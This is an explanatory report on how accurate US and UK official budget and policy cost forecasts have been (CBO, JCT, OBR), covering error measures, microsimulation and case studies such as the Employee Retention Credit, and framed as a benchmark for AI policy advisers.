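# How accurate policy impact forecasts have been, and what to expect of AI policy advisers

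## What a policy impact forecast is and how its accuracy is judged

A policy impact forecast is an estimate of what a change in taxes, benefits or public services will cost and whom it will affect. Governments need these forecasts because they have to decide before they can see the results. A parliament voting on a new child benefit, for example, wants to know roughly how much it will cost and how many families will claim it. Official offices in the United States and the United Kingdom have produced such forecasts for long enough to have a track record. People have begun to put the same questions to AI policy advisers, meaning AI systems (usually language models with tools) that estimate what a policy would cost or do. The official forecasters' record is the natural benchmark for judging them.

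Three offices produce most of the forecasts discussed in this report. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that serves the US Congress, projects the federal budget and estimates what bills would cost. The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of Congress with a nonpartisan staff, produces the official estimates for all US tax legislation. In the UK, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and the public finances twice a year and scrutinises the government's own estimates of what its tax and welfare measures will cost.

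### Baselines and cost estimates

These offices produce two kinds of forecast. A baseline projection forecasts the budget, or one programme, assuming current law doesn't change. CBO projects the current year and the next ten, while the OBR projects five years ahead. A cost estimate forecasts how much a proposed law would change the budget relative to the baseline. Americans call this a score and the British call it a costing. In an example from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office*, a programme would cost $100 billion over ten years under the baseline and $90 billion under a bill, so CBO scores the bill as saving $10 billion.

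The programme in this example may still cost more each year than it does today, because the comparison is with a projected future rather than with the present. This produces some results that look odd at first. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members of Congress, ran two public tax models on a proposal to limit the deduction for state and local taxes to $10,000. CRS's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) reports estimated revenue gains of $155 billion and $164 billion over ten years, with none after 2030, because current law already returns the limit to $10,000 in that year. Similarly, when the UK government cancelled a rise in fuel duty planned for September 2014, the cancellation counted as a cost, although the duty that drivers paid did not change.

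Both products are conditional forecasts, meaning they apply only if their stated assumptions hold. CBO does not try to predict how Congress might amend existing laws, and its analysts cost a bill as written, whatever its sponsors intended (*An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, 2026). Both US offices also give each estimate as a single number with no range, called a point estimate. Congress's budget resolutions require this of the JCT. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and the OBR asks whether each government costing is "reasonable and central".

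A costing has three parts, which OBR's *Policy costings and our forecast* (2014) illustrates with a cut in beer duty. Analysts forecast how much beer people would buy if the duty stayed the same (the baseline). They apply the new rate to that same quantity (the static effect). Then they allow for people buying more beer because it is cheaper (the behavioural response, a change in what people or firms do because the policy changed). With t for the duty rate, Q for the quantity, and 0 and 1 marking the old and new policy:

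change in revenue = (t1 − t0) × Q0 + t1 × (Q1 − Q0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drinkers would buy 100 million pints at a duty of 50p a pint, and that the government cuts the duty to 45p. If sales stayed the same, the government would lose £5 million, which is the static effect. If sales instead rise to 102 million pints, the extra two million bring in £0.9 million, so the cut costs £4.1 million. Real responses can be small. UK fuel duty costings of the time assumed that a 1 percent fall in pump prices would raise fuel consumption by 0.07 percent at first and 0.13 percent in the long run.

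This kind of estimate still holds total national output fixed. The JCT's conventional estimates, for example, let people shift income, spending and working hours only within that total. When offices also let output respond, they call it dynamic analysis or dynamic scoring.

### Why the effect of a law is hard to check

Anyone can compare a baseline with the government's accounts once the year is over. OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) notes that UK law requires the OBR to do so at least once a year, and CBO's analysts review the Treasury's figures after each fiscal year ends. But legislators usually change the law after a baseline is made. To judge the projection itself, analysts must first estimate the effect of every law passed since then and remove it from the comparison.

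With a cost estimate the difficulty is much worse. The effect of a policy is

effect = outcome with the policy − outcome without it

and only one of these two outcomes ever happens. The other is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the policy (or, if the bill failed, what would have happened with it). No ledger records it. CBO (2025), in a primer on uncertainty, described an estimate for legislation as the difference between two uncertain elements, and the passing of time resolves just one of them.

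Suppose an office projects that a programme will cost $500 million under current law and $520 million under a bill, so it scores the bill at $20 million. Congress passes the bill and the programme costs $540 million. The law may have cost $40 million, double the estimate, or it may have cost exactly $20 million, if a recession would have raised the programme's cost to $520 million without it. The accounts show $540 million in either case, so they can't settle whether the score was wrong.

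In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections*, Doug Elmendorf (2013), then CBO's director, gave a member of Congress further reasons why a law's effect can be impossible to determine even in retrospect. He said that legislators sometimes amend a bill after CBO has estimated its cost, that the money may be a small part of a large account, and that most of the bills CBO assesses never become law. The exceptions are mostly new programmes with their own line in the accounts, such as Medicare's prescription drug benefit, which he called a relatively rare case.

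Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a policy by comparing people it reached with similar people it did not. This can be very good evidence, but it is still an estimate, so the "actual" figure used to check a cost estimate is itself partly a forecast, with its own error.

There is one consolation. Write the error in a cost estimate as

error in the effect = (error in the outcome with the policy) − (error in the outcome without it)

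and it follows that any mistake common to both sides drops out. The National Research Council's *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991), a review of US policy models, concluded from this that estimates of differences are generally more certain than estimates of levels. The two tax models that CRS compared show how it works. Their projections of total income tax run about 9 percent below CBO's, partly because they leave out items such as taxes that estates and trusts pay. Those items are missing from the run with the reform and from the run without it, so the gap does little harm to the estimated effect of a rate change.

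Errors in the baseline don't always cancel out fully. If the economic forecast is too gloomy, for instance, a bill that extends unemployment benefits will look more expensive than it is, because the error raises the estimated cost of the extension as well as the baseline. A wholly new programme has no existing spending to subtract, so any error in forecasting its level stays in the estimate.

### How a microsimulation model works

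Many of these estimates come from microsimulation models, programs that apply tax and benefit rules to a sample of households and add up the results for the population. Guy Orcutt and his colleagues pioneered the method in the 1950s, and models of household taxes and benefits followed in the 1980s, once survey data and computing power were available. Figari, Paulus and Sutherland (2014), in *Microsimulation and Policy Analysis*, contrast it with the older practice of working out taxes and benefits for a few typical families, which helps to explain a policy but cannot show its effect on the whole income distribution.

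It is easiest to follow one household through the steps. The figures are invented.

1. Analysts take a sample of real households or tax returns. One record in it is a couple with two children who earned £20,000.
2. Each record carries a weight, the number of households in the population for which it stands. The couple stands for 1,500.
3. The data are always some years old, so analysts update them to the forecast year. They raise incomes in line with recorded and forecast growth and adjust the weights to match population projections. The couple now earns £22,000 and stands for 1,450 households.
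4. The program applies the tax and benefit rules to every record, once under current law and once under the proposed law. Under the proposal the couple qualifies for a new benefit of £1,000 a year.
5. Not everyone who qualifies for a benefit claims it. The share who do is the take-up, and the model needs an assumption about it, say 60 percent for couples like this one.
6. If the analysts expect a behavioural response, they change the records accordingly: some people work fewer hours, others sell shares earlier to avoid a tax.
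7. The program multiplies each result by its weight and adds everything up. The couple contributes 1,450 × 60 percent × £1,000, or £870,000. The total under the proposed law minus the total under current law is the estimated effect.

Models differ in how many of these steps they include. A static model applies the rules and holds behaviour fixed, a behavioural model estimates how people will respond, and a dynamic model simulates each person's later years, which matters for pensions. Figari and colleagues write that much modern work combines the three.

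Errors can enter at every step, and some steps are much less certain than others. For the UK's 2014 Budget, officials costed an income tax change using records from 2011-12. The OBR still regarded such costings as fairly certain, because the records are detailed and the models familiar. Take-up is less certain. The estimated cost of Universal Credit, a single payment that was to replace several older benefits, was proportional to the assumed take-up. Behaviour can be even harder to predict. UK officials assumed no response in the taxable income of people affected by recent changes to the tax-free allowance, but a substantial response among the highest earners.

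CRS's comparison of two models shows how much the starting data matter. Both models begin from the same file of 2015 tax returns. They nearly agree on the revenue from raising the top income tax rate from 37 to 39.6 percent, at $459 billion and $465 billion over ten years. They forecast very different losses from cutting the top tax rate on capital gains from 20 to 18 percent, at $220 billion and $122 billion. Only one model assumes that investors would respond to the cut by selling more assets, but CRS found that giving either model the other's assumption would widen the gap. The gap more likely comes from how each team reconstructed capital gains from old data.

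The near agreement on the top rate does not prove that either model is right, because both could share a mistake in the 2015 file. Finding out whether they are right requires external validation, which means comparing a model's output with administrative records or other evidence of what happened. The National Research Council warned that the records may contain errors too. For example, some of the detailed figures on US welfare recipients came from a sample of cases.

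### Measuring the error

Where there is an actual figure to compare with, the usual measure is the percentage error:

percentage error = (projected − actual) ÷ actual × 100

A positive error means the projection was too high, overestimating either the cost of a spending policy or the revenue from a tax. Percentage errors can mislead when the actual figure is small. If officials expected a policy to cost £5 million and it cost £1 million, the error is 400 percent, though few people would worry about a £4 million difference. Deficits can be close to zero, so it makes more sense to state their errors as a share of national output.

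One forecast tells little about a forecaster, so analysts summarise many. With n forecasts:

bias = sum of the errors ÷ n

mean absolute error = sum of the errors with their signs dropped ÷ n

Bias shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and the mean absolute error shows how far off they typically are. If one forecast is 10 percent too high and another is 10 percent too low, the bias is (10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 0 and the mean absolute error is (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 percent. If both are 10 percent too high, the bias and the mean absolute error are both 10 percent. Consistent errors like these are less of a problem, because a reader who knows about them can correct for them.

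Neither measure tests whether a forecaster knows how uncertain a forecast is. For that the forecaster has to publish a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80 percent. Then

coverage = number of outcomes inside their intervals ÷ number of intervals

Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. About 80 percent of outcomes should fall inside an office's 80 percent intervals, for example, and if only half do, the intervals are too narrow. Small samples can mislead. Even when a forecaster's 80 percent intervals are exactly right, six or fewer of ten outcomes will fall inside them about one time in eight, assuming the forecasts are independent. Budget forecasts seldom are, because a single recession can throw off all of them at once.

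A point estimate has no coverage because it gives no range that the outcome could fall outside. Researchers can still check whether CBO's or the JCT's scores tend to be too high or too low and how large the errors are, at least for laws whose effects can be measured.

### Errors that cancel out

An accurate total can also hide errors in its parts that offset each other. Many costings multiply several estimates together. For a 2023 rail safety bill, CBO expected about 80 spills of hazardous material a year and an average response cost of about $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year. Each estimate has its own error, and the errors multiply.

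Imagine a new benefit of £1,000 a year for low-income families. The forecast is

1,000,000 eligible families × 60 percent take-up × £1,000 = £600 million

and the outcome is

900,000 eligible families × 75 percent take-up × £1,000 = £675 million

Because the benefit is new, spending on it without the law would have been zero, so the counterfactual, which is usually hard to estimate, is known here. The forecast of total spending was 11 percent too low (600 − 675, divided by 675). The forecast of eligible families was 11 percent too high and the forecast of take-up was 20 percent too low, which together give 1.11 × 0.80 = 0.89, the same 11 percent shortfall. The error in the total is smaller than the error in take-up partly by luck, because the analysts' overestimate of eligible families offset some of their underestimate of take-up.

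If the analysts had assumed take-up of 67.5 percent, they would have forecast the correct total of £675 million, but both of the underlying numbers would still have been wrong. Anyone who checked only the total would have missed both errors.

Offsetting errors cause trouble when someone uses the same model for a different question. Suppose the government now pays the benefit automatically to every eligible family, so that take-up no longer matters. The model still assumes a million families and forecasts a cost of £1 billion. The true cost is £900 million. The forecast is too high because nothing now offsets the model's original error in the number of families.

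## The US Congressional Budget Office's budget projections since the 1980s

CBO's usable data on its own accuracy start in the early 1980s and cover several recessions, a financial crisis and a pandemic. The data are by fiscal year, which runs from October to September and takes the name of the calendar year in which it ends.

### How CBO grades itself

The first year of a spring baseline is the fiscal year already under way. CBO mainly grades its projections for the following year, which it calls the budget year, because its analysts use this baseline to score bills affecting that year. For fiscal 2025, CBO (2026) graded its June 2024 projections. Every few years, CBO also publishes a longer evaluation that covers the sixth year of each baseline as well, and sometimes the eleventh.

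To keep later laws from counting as errors, CBO's analysts add the estimated effect of each one to the old projection. CBO (2023) gives an example in its evaluation of federal spending, or outlays, from 1984 to 2021. In March 2020 it projected outlays of $4,817 billion for fiscal 2021. Laws passed after that date, many of them responses to the pandemic, added an estimated $2,202 billion. CBO also took off $1 billion for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two housing-finance companies that it and the Administration account for differently. The adjusted projection was $7,018 billion and actual outlays were $6,827 billion, so

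percentage error = (7,018 − 6,827) ÷ 6,827 × 100 = 2.8 percent

Without the adjustment, the projection would have looked 29 percent too low.

The $2,202 billion is a sum of cost estimates, so any mistake in them stays in the projection error. One example is a tax credit that Congress created in 2020 for employers who kept paying their staff during the pandemic. The JCT estimated that the credit would have no effect on the budget after fiscal 2022, and CBO's baseline followed that estimate. But employers could still amend old tax returns, and far more did so than expected. CBO (2023) put the credit's cost in fiscal 2023 at about $120 billion and counted it as projection error.

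CBO evaluates its baseline and its estimates for new laws together because Congress uses the two combined to enforce its budget rules. But nobody can work out from these totals how accurate the estimate for any single law was.

### The record for the year ahead

CBO's mean absolute error for the budget year is about 6 percent for revenues and 3 percent for outlays. For the deficit, it is 1.1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). In 2025, that would have been roughly $330 billion, compared with a deficit of $1.8 trillion.

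The bias in CBO's projections is much smaller than the typical error. CBO has overestimated revenues about as often as it has underestimated them. It has overestimated outlays about three-quarters of the time and deficits about two-thirds of the time, but the average deficit error, with overestimates and underestimates offsetting each other, is only 0.2 percent of GDP.

The deficit is the difference between two much larger numbers, revenues and outlays, so errors in projecting them can offset each other. For fiscal 2022, CBO's projections were 10 percent too low for revenues and 5 percent too low for outlays, according to its *Accuracy of Projections* page, but the deficit error was only 0.8 percent of GDP. For fiscal 2024, the revenue projection was only 1 percent too low and the outlay projection was 6 percent too low, but the deficit error was larger, at 1.1 percent of GDP (CBO 2025).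 The deficit error for fiscal 2019 was 0.1 percent of GDP (CBO 2019).

### Errors by item and by distance

Some parts of the budget are much easier to forecast than others. Among revenues, the mean absolute error for the budget year is 3 percent for payroll taxes, 8 percent for individual income taxes and 18 percent for corporate income taxes. Corporate tax receipts depend on profits, which can collapse in a recession. CBO overestimated corporate tax receipts for 2009 by 119 percent.

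The table gives mean absolute errors for spending, in percent, from CBO's evaluation of outlays. Medicare is health insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid is health insurance for people with low incomes. Discretionary spending is what Congress sets each year, such as most of the defence budget.

| Item | Budget year | Sixth year | Eleventh year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
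| Discretionary spending | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Medicare | 3.5 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Medicaid | 3.8 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
| Net interest on the debt | 8.9 | 58.1 | 106.4 |

Social Security, the public pension and disability programme, is easy to forecast because few people join or leave it in any one year and a formula sets their benefits. Most of the error comes from the annual adjustment for inflation. In 2004, for example, CBO expected an adjustment of 2.2 percent for 2009, but the actual figure was 5.8 percent.

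Projections of interest on the debt are at the other extreme. Their error was 106 percent, so the typical projection for the eleventh year was about twice the actual figure. In March 2011 CBO expected the interest rate on 10-year Treasury notes to average 4.8 percent through 2021, but it averaged 2.1 percent. The government paid about $350 billion in net interest in 2021, while CBO had projected more than $940 billion.

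CBO's projections also become more biased the further ahead they extend. In its 2020 evaluation of revenue projections, CBO found an average overestimate of 1.2 percent for the budget year and 5.6 percent for the sixth year, with a mean absolute error of 9.9 percent in the sixth year. For outlays, CBO found in 2017 an average overestimate of 3.0 percent and a mean absolute error of 5.9 percent in the sixth year. All 16 of the eleventh-year outlay projections that CBO has been able to check were too high, more than half of them by over 10 percent.

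CBO's projections of revenues and outlays both tended to be too high, so the errors partly cancelled out in its deficit projections. In 2019, CBO found that its sixth-year deficit projections were too low by an average of only 0.1 percent of GDP, although the mean absolute error was 2 percent of GDP. Debt is harder to project because each year's deficit error adds to the last, and the mean absolute error at the sixth year was 7.1 percent of GDP. A later evaluation, which CBO (2024) extended to 2023, found that deficit projections have tended to be too high.

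Correcting for a bias this consistent can increase the error just when accuracy matters. A reader who marked down CBO's interest projections after three decades of overestimates would have done worse in fiscal 2023, when rates rose sharply and the unadjusted projection was already 33 percent too low.

### Economy, technical factors and law

CBO attributes the gaps between its projections and actual outcomes to three causes. Economic errors come from its forecasts of variables such as growth, inflation and interest rates. Legislative changes are the effects of new laws, which it removes as described above. All remaining errors are technical, including mistakes in the estimates for those laws.

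CBO's worst economic errors come from recessions it did not see coming. In January 2008, it overestimated 2009 revenues by 25 percent. In its 2015 review of revenue forecasts, CBO found that leaving out the four of 32 projections made at or near the peak of a boom cut the mean absolute error by about a third.

Even a perfect forecast of GDP would have left much of the revenue error. At the two-year horizon, errors in revenue as a share of GDP were a little over twice as large as errors in GDP. Revenue's share of GDP depends on who earns the income and in what form. For example, capital gains can fall faster than the economy, and the highest earners, who pay the highest rates, can lose more income than others.

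CBO's technical errors often come from recognizing changes late. Growth in Medicare spending slowed sharply between 1996 and 2002, and CBO took several years to accept that the slowdown wasn't temporary. It was also slow to recognize another slowdown around the 2007–2009 recession. In discretionary spending, CBO's usual mistake is expecting agencies to spend their money faster than they do.

New laws usually cause larger gaps between CBO's original projections and actual spending than either kind of error does. This is true of both discretionary spending and mandatory spending (mostly benefit programmes that run without annual approval), but not of interest, where projection errors were nearly three times the size of legislative effects. A raw baseline is therefore a poor guide to what the government will spend, even when CBO has made few mistakes.

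### Fiscal 2025 and the tariffs

In fiscal 2025, revenues were $334 billion, or 6 percent, above CBO's June 2024 projection, adjusted for later laws. Outlays were $121 billion, or 2 percent, above it. Because revenues exceeded the projection by more than outlays did, CBO overestimated the deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP.

Customs duties account for $119 billion of the error in CBO's revenue projection. CBO had projected $76 billion, but the government collected $195 billion, mostly because the new Administration raised tariffs starting in February 2025. CBO's January 2025 projections also left out these increases, because they reflected the tariffs in place on January 17, three days before the new president took office.

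Without customs duties, the June 2024 projection overestimated the deficit by $95 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP. CBO noted that this was about three-tenths of its average error over the previous 40 years. The comparison makes CBO look somewhat more accurate than it should, since the 40-year average still includes the surprises that earlier administrations caused. Two larger errors also partly offset each other, as revenues other than customs duties were $216 billion higher than projected and outlays were $121 billion higher. CBO underestimated individual income taxes by $163 billion, probably in part because share prices rose much more than it expected, and Medicaid spending by $66 billion.

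The forecast was mostly right as an estimate of what the tariffs of the time would raise, since CBO attributes nearly all of the gap to the higher rates, but it was badly wrong as a prediction of what the government would collect. Anyone who wanted to know how much the Treasury would need to borrow also needed to know what would happen if tariffs changed, which a single baseline couldn't show.

Under a long-standing agreement with the budget committees of Congress, CBO leaves a change in administrative policy out of its baseline until the Administration has taken clear, official and public action on it. The rule makes sense because if CBO built a likely tariff increase into the baseline, a bill imposing that increase would appear to raise little money. However, once an agency formally proposes a regulation, CBO includes it at some probability, often 50 percent.

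The same assumption caused an error in the opposite direction a year later. In February 2026 CBO projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal 2026, assuming that the tariffs of November 2025 would continue. That month the Supreme Court struck down many of them. Inland News Today's *Deficit will be $200B more than initially anticipated* (2026) reported that by August CBO expected customs receipts to fall about $250 billion short of its earlier projections and the deficit to reach $2.1 trillion. The Straits Times' *Tariff refunds trigger widening in US budget gap for 2026* (2026) had already attributed the year's first widening of the deficit to refunds of the illegal duties. The final deficit was $1.99 trillion, between CBO's two projections, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

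### Fiscal 2023

In May 2022 CBO underestimated the fiscal 2023 deficit by about $1 trillion, or 3.9 percent of GDP, more than three times its usual error. Outlays were 9 percent higher than projected and revenues 11 percent lower, so this time both errors increased the deficit. No single assumption explains the miss. The table groups the causes, in billions of dollars, using a rough breakdown that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, gave Congress. *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections* (Swagel 2024) accounts for only about half of the revenue error, because detailed tax data arrive up to two years late.

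| Cause | Outlays too low by | Revenues too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by the Administration | 185 | 120 |
| Economic forecast | 220 | 40 |
| Employee retention tax credit | 50 | 70 |
| Other or not yet explained | 109 | 247 |
| Total | 564 | 477 |

The Administration's actions included easier repayment terms for student loans, the rescue of depositors at failed banks, and later tax deadlines for most Californians after natural disasters. The main problem in the economic forecast was interest rates. CBO expected the rate on three-month Treasury bills to average 1.8 percent in 2023, but it averaged 4.8 percent.

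The size of the 2023 deficit error also depends on what CBO chose to count. In September 2022 the Administration recorded a $379 billion cost for a plan to cancel student debt, and in August 2023, after the Supreme Court blocked the plan, it reversed $333 billion of that cost. CBO excluded both entries from its evaluation because it considered them unusual. Counting the reversal would have reduced the error to about $700 billion, or roughly 2.6 percent of GDP. This exclusion made CBO's record look worse, unlike the exclusion of customs duties, which made 2025 look better.

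### Other forecasters, and no forecast at all

CBO has mostly compared its budget projections with the Administration's. The two are about equally accurate one year ahead. In the 2020 evaluation, the mean absolute error for revenues was 4.9 percent for CBO and 5.2 percent for the Administration. At the sixth year, CBO's error was 9.9 percent against the Administration's 11.5 percent, and its bias was smaller. Because the Administration has different staff and a political interest in the result, the similarity suggests that most of the error comes from events that neither could foresee.

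The comparison with private forecasters covers the economy rather than the budget. CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) found that its forecasts and the Blue Chip consensus (an average of private forecasts) tended to be less biased than the Administration's on output growth but more biased on interest rates. Like CBO, private forecasters failed to predict the rise in interest rates in 2022. Almost none of the more than 30 professionals in one survey expected rates as high as they turned out to be. CBO's forecast was at the low end of the middle two-thirds of the survey's forecasts, but CBO was at a disadvantage because it had finished its forecast in March, two months before the survey came out.

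A tougher test is to compare CBO with a naive forecast that each year's deficit will be the same share of GDP as the previous year's. The deficit was 6.3 percent of GDP in 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2025 (House Budget Committee, 2026), so the naive forecast for 2025 would have missed by 0.5 points, less than CBO's 0.7. The naive forecast would also have done better in 2024. The reported deficit for 2023 was a little over 6 percent of GDP, so the naive error was close to zero, while CBO's was 1.1 percent.

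This doesn't prove that CBO's work adds nothing. The naive forecast for 2024 did well because the student loan reversal lowered the reported 2023 deficit. Without that entry, it would have missed by about 1.3 points. It also uses a final figure for the previous year that CBO doesn't have in spring. Two years are far too few for a fair test, though CBO publishes the data needed to run it over four decades. Even if the naive forecast were more accurate, it couldn't replace a baseline, because it doesn't project Medicaid or corporate tax separately, and scoring a bill requires such projections.

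### Ranges and whether they hold

CBO builds ranges for its baseline from its own past errors. It ranks the errors, drops the highest and lowest sixths, and uses the spread of the middle two-thirds as a guide to future errors. In 2019 it gave a two-thirds chance that a budget-year deficit would differ from the projection by no more than 1.1 percent of GDP (quoted in National Taxpayers Union, *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections*, 2019). The range allows for mistakes about the economy and the programmes but, like the baseline, assumes no new laws.

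Such a range contains about two-thirds of the past errors used to build it, so only later outcomes can test it. From fiscal 2022 to 2025 the deficit errors were 0.8, 3.9, 1.1 and 0.7 percent of GDP. Two were inside the range, one was on its edge and one was far outside. These results are consistent with a two-thirds range, but four years that include a pandemic's aftermath are too few to show that the range is well calibrated.

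The size of the errors is more informative. CBO also uses the root mean square error, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so that large errors count for more. If errors followed a normal curve around zero, about two-thirds would be smaller than this figure. For two-year revenue forecasts it was 7.4 percent, and three-quarters of the 32 errors were smaller, so a range based on it looks slightly too wide. But the 25 percent error for 2009 was more than three times the root mean square error, and under a normal curve an error that large would occur less than once in a thousand forecasts. The 2023 deficit error was also three times the root mean square error in the 2019 evaluation, which was 1.3 percent of GDP. CBO's ranges describe ordinary years fairly well, but occasional errors are likely to fall far outside them.

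### What critics and CBO make of the record

Bruce Thompson, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, cites the fiscal 2025 results as further proof that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong". He also argues that CBO keeps underestimating revenue, which encourages tax increases. Nearly any point estimate turns out wrong, so his first claim is little evidence about whether the forecasts are useful. The second has some recent support, since by his count CBO underestimated corporate tax receipts in five of the last six years. Over the whole period, though, CBO has overestimated revenues on average, and in 2023 it did so by 11 percent. More than a third of its 2025 underestimate came from customs duties, which rose because the government had raised tariffs.

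An earlier RealClearMarkets article, *Congress Should Look at CBO Revenue Forecasts with Caution* (2025), applied the 6 percent error to ten years of revenue and concluded that the forecast could be off by $4.1 trillion. This is a reasonable warning about the size of the error, since errors grow the further ahead a forecast extends, but the forecast could be either too high or too low. The article also credited CBO for publishing its errors every year.

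CBO attributes its errors to recessions, interest rates and decisions by the Administration, which it says are hard or impossible to predict. It also says that it uses the evaluations to improve its methods. But its 2015 review found a weakness in its own forecasting. CBO tended to revise successive revenue forecasts in the same direction, which suggests that it was slow to take in new information. Correcting for this tendency at the time wouldn't have made the forecasts more accurate overall, because the tendency varied too much from one period to the next.

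The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, drew a different lesson and called on Congress to revise the baseline rules. Congress bears at least some of the responsibility, because it wrote the rules that CBO follows. But if the baseline tried to anticipate new laws, CBO would have to forecast the votes of the members of Congress it advises.

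## US laws whose cost could be checked afterwards

CBO publishes the average error of its budget projections but not of its cost estimates. The reasons, as Elmendorf told Congress, are that most bills never pass and that the cost of most new laws cannot be separated from other spending in an existing programme's accounts.

The cost of a change to food stamps can be hard to measure afterwards. The Department of Agriculture sets the maximum benefit by pricing a basket of foods, and in 2021 it revised the basket. CBO estimated in June 2022 that the revision and higher food prices would together add between $250 billion and $300 billion to spending over ten years. In 2024 the chairman of the House Budget Committee asked what the revision was costing. According to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing*, analysts could no longer isolate its effect, because food prices,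 the number of recipients and the law had all changed. An agency made this increase, but the cost of a law that raised benefits would be just as hard to find.

### Estimates that CBO could trace

In a few cases analysts can compare a law's actual cost with its original estimate. The table gives the examples Elmendorf chose, in billions of dollars. Positive errors are again overestimates.

| Law | What CBO projected | Projected | Actual | Error |
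|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare drug benefit, 2003 | Net cost through 2013 | 552 | 358 | +54% |
| Recovery Act, 2009 | Spending, 2009–2012 | 519 | 555 | −6% |
| Balanced Budget Act, 1997 | Receipts from spectrum auctions | 25 | about 17 | about +50% |
| Deficit Reduction Act, 2005 | Receipts from spectrum auctions | 25 | about 32 | about −23% |
| Emergency unemployment benefits, 12 laws from 2008 | Cost through 2012 | 199 | 208 | −4% |

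Medicare Part D, the drug benefit, had the largest forecast error. Elmendorf put the error at 35 percent because he divided by the projection instead of the outcome. His outcome figure also includes an estimate of $54 billion for 2013, a year that had not yet ended. When CBO scored the law, drug spending had recently grown faster than its long-run trend, and analysts assumed it would keep doing so for most of the next decade. Growth fell below the trend before the programme started in 2006, probably because patents on many brand-name drugs expired, patients switched to cheaper generics, and companies launched few new drugs. Fewer people also enrolled than CBO expected.

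The auctions sold licences to use parts of the radio spectrum. CBO expected them to raise $25 billion under each of the two laws. It overestimated one total and underestimated the other, so the combined receipts of about $49 billion were close to the projected $50 billion. The value of a licence depends on technology, market conditions and the plans of individual wireless companies, and CBO also has to guess how much spectrum the government will have to sell.

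CBO seems to have done well in estimating the cost of the 2009 Recovery Act, a package of spending and tax cuts meant to lift the economy out of recession. Transport spending through 2012 came to $37.3 billion, about 1 percent below the estimate, and CBO was also close on the amount in each year. The act as a whole cost more than estimated because the economy recovered more slowly than CBO had forecast, which raised the cost of unemployment benefits, food stamps and refundable tax credits.

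CBO's forecasts for some of these parts were far too low. *Scoring CBO's Scores*, by the Foundation for Government Accountability (FGA), a think tank that campaigns against the expansion of welfare programmes, collects the figures. CBO expected the food stamp increase to cost $20 billion over ten years and estimated in 2019 that it had cost $43 billion. Its figure for the unemployment provisions rose from $39 billion to $64 billion. Even the $43 billion is an estimate, since food stamps existed before the law and many people would have claimed them anyway.

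The cost estimate for emergency unemployment benefits was more accurate, with an error of less than 5 percent, although the cost depended on the same weak economy. The $199 billion total combines estimates for 12 separate laws, so analysts could use a newer unemployment forecast each time Congress changed or extended the programme. A single estimate made in 2008 would probably have been much less accurate.

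### The Employee Retention Credit

The tax credit for employers who kept their staff during the pandemic, which added to CBO's error for fiscal 2023, dates from March 2020. Employers qualified if a government order had suspended their business or their revenue had fallen sharply. The credit was worth up to $5,000 per employee at first, and later up to $7,000 per employee per quarter. *The Cost of the Employee Retention Tax Credit* (Murphy, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, adds up the JCT's estimates for the four laws involved. The JCT expected the credit to cost $55 billion under the first law. It estimated that two extensions would add $21 billion and $10 billion and that a later cut would save $8 billion, for a total of $78 billion.

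At first this looked far too high. Swagel (2021) told a senator in *CBO Estimates Employee Retention Credit Claims* that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had processed only about $18 billion of claims by mid-July 2021. He suggested that low use of the credit might be one reason tax revenue was running above forecast.

By the end of 2023, employers had claimed about $50 billion in credits on original tax returns and another $180 billion on amended ones, according to CBO. In *COVID-19 Relief* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the cost through June 2025 at $283 billion. The IRS paid 83 percent of the refunds in 2022 or later, after the period the credit was meant to cover. Murphy projected a final cost of $302 billion, nearly four times the JCT's total.

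Employers could amend their 2021 returns until April 2025, long after the JCT expected payments to end. In December 2020 Congress also opened the credit, retroactively, to firms that had received forgivable pandemic loans. The law covered any business that an order had "fully or partially suspended" but did not define those words, and nobody kept a central record of the many state and local orders. IRS officials also could not easily check whether an employer had lost enough revenue to qualify, because the claim form did not ask how much it had lost.

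These gaps attracted promoters, who charged large upfront fees or a share of the refund. Lucas Goodman, in a 2023 paper that Murphy cites, found that using one of the most aggressive preparers raised the likelihood of claiming from 27 to 95 percent. Employers risked little, because until July 2025 the IRS could not fine them for an erroneous refund claim on this kind of tax.

Nobody knows how much of the $224 billion overrun was improper. GAO reports that the IRS never made the estimate of improper payments that the law requires, and that the Treasury considered one unnecessary for short-term pandemic programmes. The total includes payments to eligible firms that claimed late and to ineligible firms. To learn from the error, forecasters need to know which group was larger, because underestimating take-up and underestimating fraud call for different corrections.

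The final cost also depended on later decisions by the IRS and Congress. In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims, with 600,000 waiting and another 50,000 arriving each week. Murphy estimates that the credit was then on course to cost $567 billion. The IRS resumed almost a year later with much slower checks, and in July 2025 Congress refused many of the remaining claims. The JCT's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about four compared with the money paid, and by a factor of about seven compared with the projected cost before the IRS stopped processing claims.

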